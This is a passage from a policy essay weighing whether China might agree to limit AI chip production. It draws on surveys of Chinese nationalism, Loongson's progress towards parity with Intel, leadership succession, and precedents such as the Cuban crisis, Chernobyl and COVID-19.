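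The two studies measured different things. Weiss writes that young Chinese may be more hawkish about policy without being more nationalist in identity. Someone can doubt that China is better than other countries and still want it to have a bigger navy. Views on policy seem more relevant to a chip agreement than pride, so her findings count against Branwen's forecast more than Johnston's count for it. But the answers she studied were not very firm. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would fall by 20 per cent if the question mentioned a fight.

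Newer surveys suggest that age affects nationalism less than the mood of the period does. *Are Chinese Youth Becoming More Nationalistic?* (Shan 2024) found that young people were still less nationalist than their elders. They were also more opposed to using force against Taiwan and had a better opinion of the United States. The Taiwan finding is hard to reconcile with Weiss's results on disputed islands, although attacking a populated island is a much graver step. But nationalism had probably risen across the whole society during the 2010s, and people of all ages had become much less likely to see the United States as a model. Young people in 2024 may therefore be more nationalist than young people were in 2014.

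Johnston's surveys ended too early to show how growing up under Xi has affected people's views. In *The Patriotic Education Campaign in Xi's China*, published in China Leadership Monitor, Suisheng Zhao argues that Xi's version of the campaign has raised a new generation of nationalists who tolerate no criticism of the Party's rule, though he adds that Chinese people have become increasingly angry with the government and with Xi himself. Zhai (2023), in *Public Opinion in a Rising Power*, grouped respondents to a nationally representative survey by the leader under whom they came of age, and found that the "Xi generation" had a different pattern of political values from earlier generations. If leaders can change a generation's outlook through its schooling, age alone can't predict how nationalist Chinese people will be in 2040.

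It is also unclear how much public nationalism matters. Duan reviewed the research and doubted that nationalism drives China's assertive foreign policy, and Johnston thought elite opinion and leaders' own preferences might matter more. Weiss thinks leaders do watch public opinion, because they fear criticism could grow into a movement, but that tough talk often satisfies the public. A government that wanted a chip agreement could probably sign one and talk tough about it. None of these surveys asked about arms control. The closest is perhaps the Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, which defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation and finds that it is not the same as disliking the United States.

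### Whether stronger states obey more

Branwen's expectation about international law resembles the American scholar G. John Ikenberry's long-held view that China can prosper within the international order built after 1945 because that order is open. Ikenberry argues that a rising China therefore has more to gain from joining the order than from overturning it. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that rising states dissatisfied with the existing rules become more likely to challenge them as they approach the strength of the most powerful state.

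The United States, the last country to become the world's leading power, helped create international institutions but also avoided being constrained by them. It proposed the League of Nations and then refused to join. In 1945 it helped design the United Nations and gave itself a veto. It championed the World Trade Organization, but from 2017 it blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases by the end of 2019.

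China looks like the more cooperative party in that dispute. In 2020 it joined the European Union and others in a substitute system for appeals. But as China gained power over supplies that other countries need, it began to use that power much as Washington does. In October 2025 it announced export rules for rare earths that would have applied to goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material. The rules closely resembled the American chip rules that Beijing condemns. China suspended them a month later as part of a truce with Trump.

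Both countries kept the rules they gained from and resisted the others, so greater strength alone doesn't make a government more law-abiding, though it does make it more willing to join agreements that preserve what it has. In chips, the status quo favours the United States, so Branwen's mechanism gives China little reason to sign until its own fabs are close to the leading edge. After that, the mechanism might work fairly well. For example, if China had the best fabs in the world, it could be willing to join an agreement that kept India from building any.

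### The forecast for 2031

Branwen thought Chinese fabs might reach the leading edge quite soon, because Hu Weiwu, the architect of the Loongson processor, had supposedly predicted parity with Intel by 2031. Fudzilla's *Loongson architect says it will take Chinese 20 years to catch up* reports a slightly different prediction from 2011. Hu thought China would need another decade to meet its own market's needs and two decades to sell chips to the United States "just like we are selling clothes and shoes". The comparison with Intel appears in the article's headline. Perry's *China Expects to Compete with Intel, in 20 Years* interprets the goal as competing with companies like Intel in the American market, which a firm can do with cheaper but worse products.

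The ten-year part of Hu's forecast failed. In 2025 China still spent more than twice as much on imported chips as it earned from exporting them. Hu kept to the twenty-year part in the mid-2010s, when he expected his processors to rival mainstream ones in another 15 years, or about 2030. But Zhou, in *Engineer on track for China’s home-grown computer chip to rival Intel*, found no product containing them on China's main shopping sites.

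Loongson has since made real progress, if its own claims are accurate. TechPowerUp's *Loongson Claims its CPU IPC Will Match AMD Zen 3* reports the company's claim that a processor due by 2023 would do as much work per clock cycle as an AMD design from 2020. Hu later said that the next model would match Intel's 12th and 13th generations, from 2021 and 2022 (Mujtaba, in *Loongson’s Chairman Says Next-Gen 3B6600 8-Core CPUs To Match Mid-High-End Intel*). That model runs at up to 3 gigahertz, while the fastest Intel chips of those generations exceed 5, so even if it did the same work per cycle, it would do only about three-fifths as much per second. By 2031 Loongson might well match Intel's chips from the early 2020s, but it probably won't have caught up with Intel's newest. Its customers are mostly the Chinese government and military, and American tariffs on Chinese chips have been 50 per cent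 since January 2025, so Hu's comparison with clothes and shoes now seems further from coming true.

Competition with Intel in ordinary processors also no longer has much effect on AI. McGuire estimates that Chinese firms now produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American ones. To catch up by 2031, China would have to multiply its output each year by about 2.2 times as much as the United States does. To catch up by 2040, it would have to multiply its output by about 1.32 times as much each year for 14 years. Catching up by 2040 is possible, especially if American growth slows, but it is not a safe assumption.

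### What parity would do

If China caught up with the United States in chip production, it would lose its best reason to refuse a limit, which is the fear that an agreement would keep it in second place. It could also worry less about cheating. If both countries secretly exceeded equal limits by 5 per cent, neither would gain on the other, whereas today the same percentage would give the United States far more extra chips than China. Inspectors in Chinese fabs would also learn little that the United States could use, because export controls would have mostly failed by then.

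But parity would also give China more to lose by agreeing. If both countries halved output today, China would lose one unit of computing power for every 50 the United States lost. At parity they would lose the same amount. China's economic loss would be larger too. TSMC's revenue was about $90 billion in 2024, more than ten times SMIC's. If China had a company of that size, a halt would put at risk revenue equal to almost half a per cent of its GDP, before counting the firms that design and use the chips. An industry this large would employ more people and have more influence in Beijing than today's, so Branwen's second premise would become more plausible as his others became less so.

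Which effect is stronger probably depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen next. If they thought China was about to overtake the United States, they would have little interest in a limit that kept the two countries level. The Soviet Union accepted a ceiling on long-range missiles once it had caught up in numbers, but neither side then expected to win the race at a bearable cost. The worst time to propose a limit may be when a country is behind but closing the gap, or believes it is, and that describes China in 2026. American leaders, seeing their lead shrink, would most want a limit just as China was losing interest in one.

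Parity would not necessarily make the Chinese public more hostile. According to Zhai, the results of the survey behind China Focus' *Youth Attitudes and U.S.-China Competition* challenge the common belief that China's growing power makes its young people hawkish. Zhai also notes that the respondents were a convenience sample of college students.

### Slower growth and a new leader

Slower growth could make China more or less willing to join an agreement. It leaves less money for fabs and could persuade leaders that China's position will no longer improve with time, giving them a reason to accept a limit early. Soviet leaders became more interested in cutting arms in the 1980s partly because their economy was stagnating. But with a shrinking workforce, China may see AI as its main hope for growth and be more reluctant to give up the chips.

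There is little sign so far that a weak economy would lead the Chinese government to stir up nationalism to distract people, as some observers fear. Growth slowed from over 10 per cent in 2010 to about 7 per cent in 2015, while nationalism in Johnston's Beijing surveys declined. Weiss adds that China has no history of starting wars as a diversion, and that a government facing a hawkish public may be more cautious, since it could start something it could not stop.

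A change of leader can have quicker effects. Soviet governments had resisted intrusive inspection for decades before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985. By December 1987 he had signed a treaty that put American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory. China changed more slowly after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and took another 16 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Xi would turn 87 in June 2040, so somebody else will probably be in charge by then. ChinaFile suggests that future leaders may come from a less nationalist generation. That would not happen soon, because both Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, were 59 when they became Party leader, and the oldest members of Johnston's younger group will not reach that age until 2038. Future leaders may also not be typical of their age group, because the Party chooses leaders for their loyalty and ambition.

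The next leader will probably be someone who rose under Xi. A new leader needs the support of the army and the security services and may not dare to begin with a concession to Washington. Xi's position is safer, and he has shown on refrigerants and climate targets that he can reverse a policy without losing face. A deal with him might therefore be easier than one with a successor in his first few years in power.

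### A serious accident

A disaster could change minds faster than any of this. McGuire cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union quickly signed their first two nuclear agreements after it. He doesn't recommend waiting for an AI equivalent, since American security would then depend on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus".

The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is weaker than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1959 to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The 1963 treaty let both keep testing underground and did not limit the number of weapons. The Soviet Union had backed down in the crisis partly because it had far fewer long-range missiles, and it spent the next decade building more. China is the weaker side in AI, and it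 could likewise respond to a crisis by trying to catch up.

An accident also differs from a confrontation in that nobody has to intend it, so the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is a closer parallel. Within five months governments had negotiated two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them afterwards, and China signed both. But no treaty capped the number of reactors. Governments treated Chernobyl as a failure of design and operation, and they could likewise respond to an AI accident by asking for better testing instead of fewer chips. The response to the break-in at Hugging Face has followed this pattern so far, with a channel for reporting incidents and no limits on chip production.

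COVID-19 is an even less encouraging precedent. It killed millions of people, including more than a million Americans, and worsened relations between Washington and Beijing. Each government blamed the other for the origin of the virus. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and by then the United States had withdrawn from the talks.

Much would therefore depend on whose system caused the accident. If it was an American system, Beijing would have a strong case for limiting American AI and would probably resist equal limits on its own. A Chinese accident would embarrass the government, which might hide what had happened, as local officials did in the first weeks of COVID-19. An accident would make a production limit more likely if it hurt both countries, if investigators in both agreed on the cause, and if better testing could not plausibly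 have prevented it, but these conditions would be hard to meet together. Having a draft agreement ready would also help. The diplomats of 1963 could act quickly because they had already spent years on the text.

### Years or decades

Branwen could wait for slow changes because he was concerned with brain emulation, which he did not expect before the 2040s. AI may leave much less time. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. This figure is hard to interpret because "capability" has no agreed unit, but at that rate capability would double 42 times before 2040, and nobody knows what even ten more doublings would bring.

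Forecasts of when AI will match people at all kinds of tasks vary widely. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The panel used a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

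If the panel is right, China has time to get a new generation of leaders, catch up in chips and acquire whatever habits come with being an established power. Metaculus's forecast leaves time for almost none of this, so Xi or his immediate successor would make the decision while China was still well behind in chips and its leaders still distrusted American inspectors. Only an accident or a better offer from Washington could change their minds that quickly.

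A limit on chip production would slow AI development, giving the other changes more time to take effect. But China would first have to sign the agreement for reasons that already exist.
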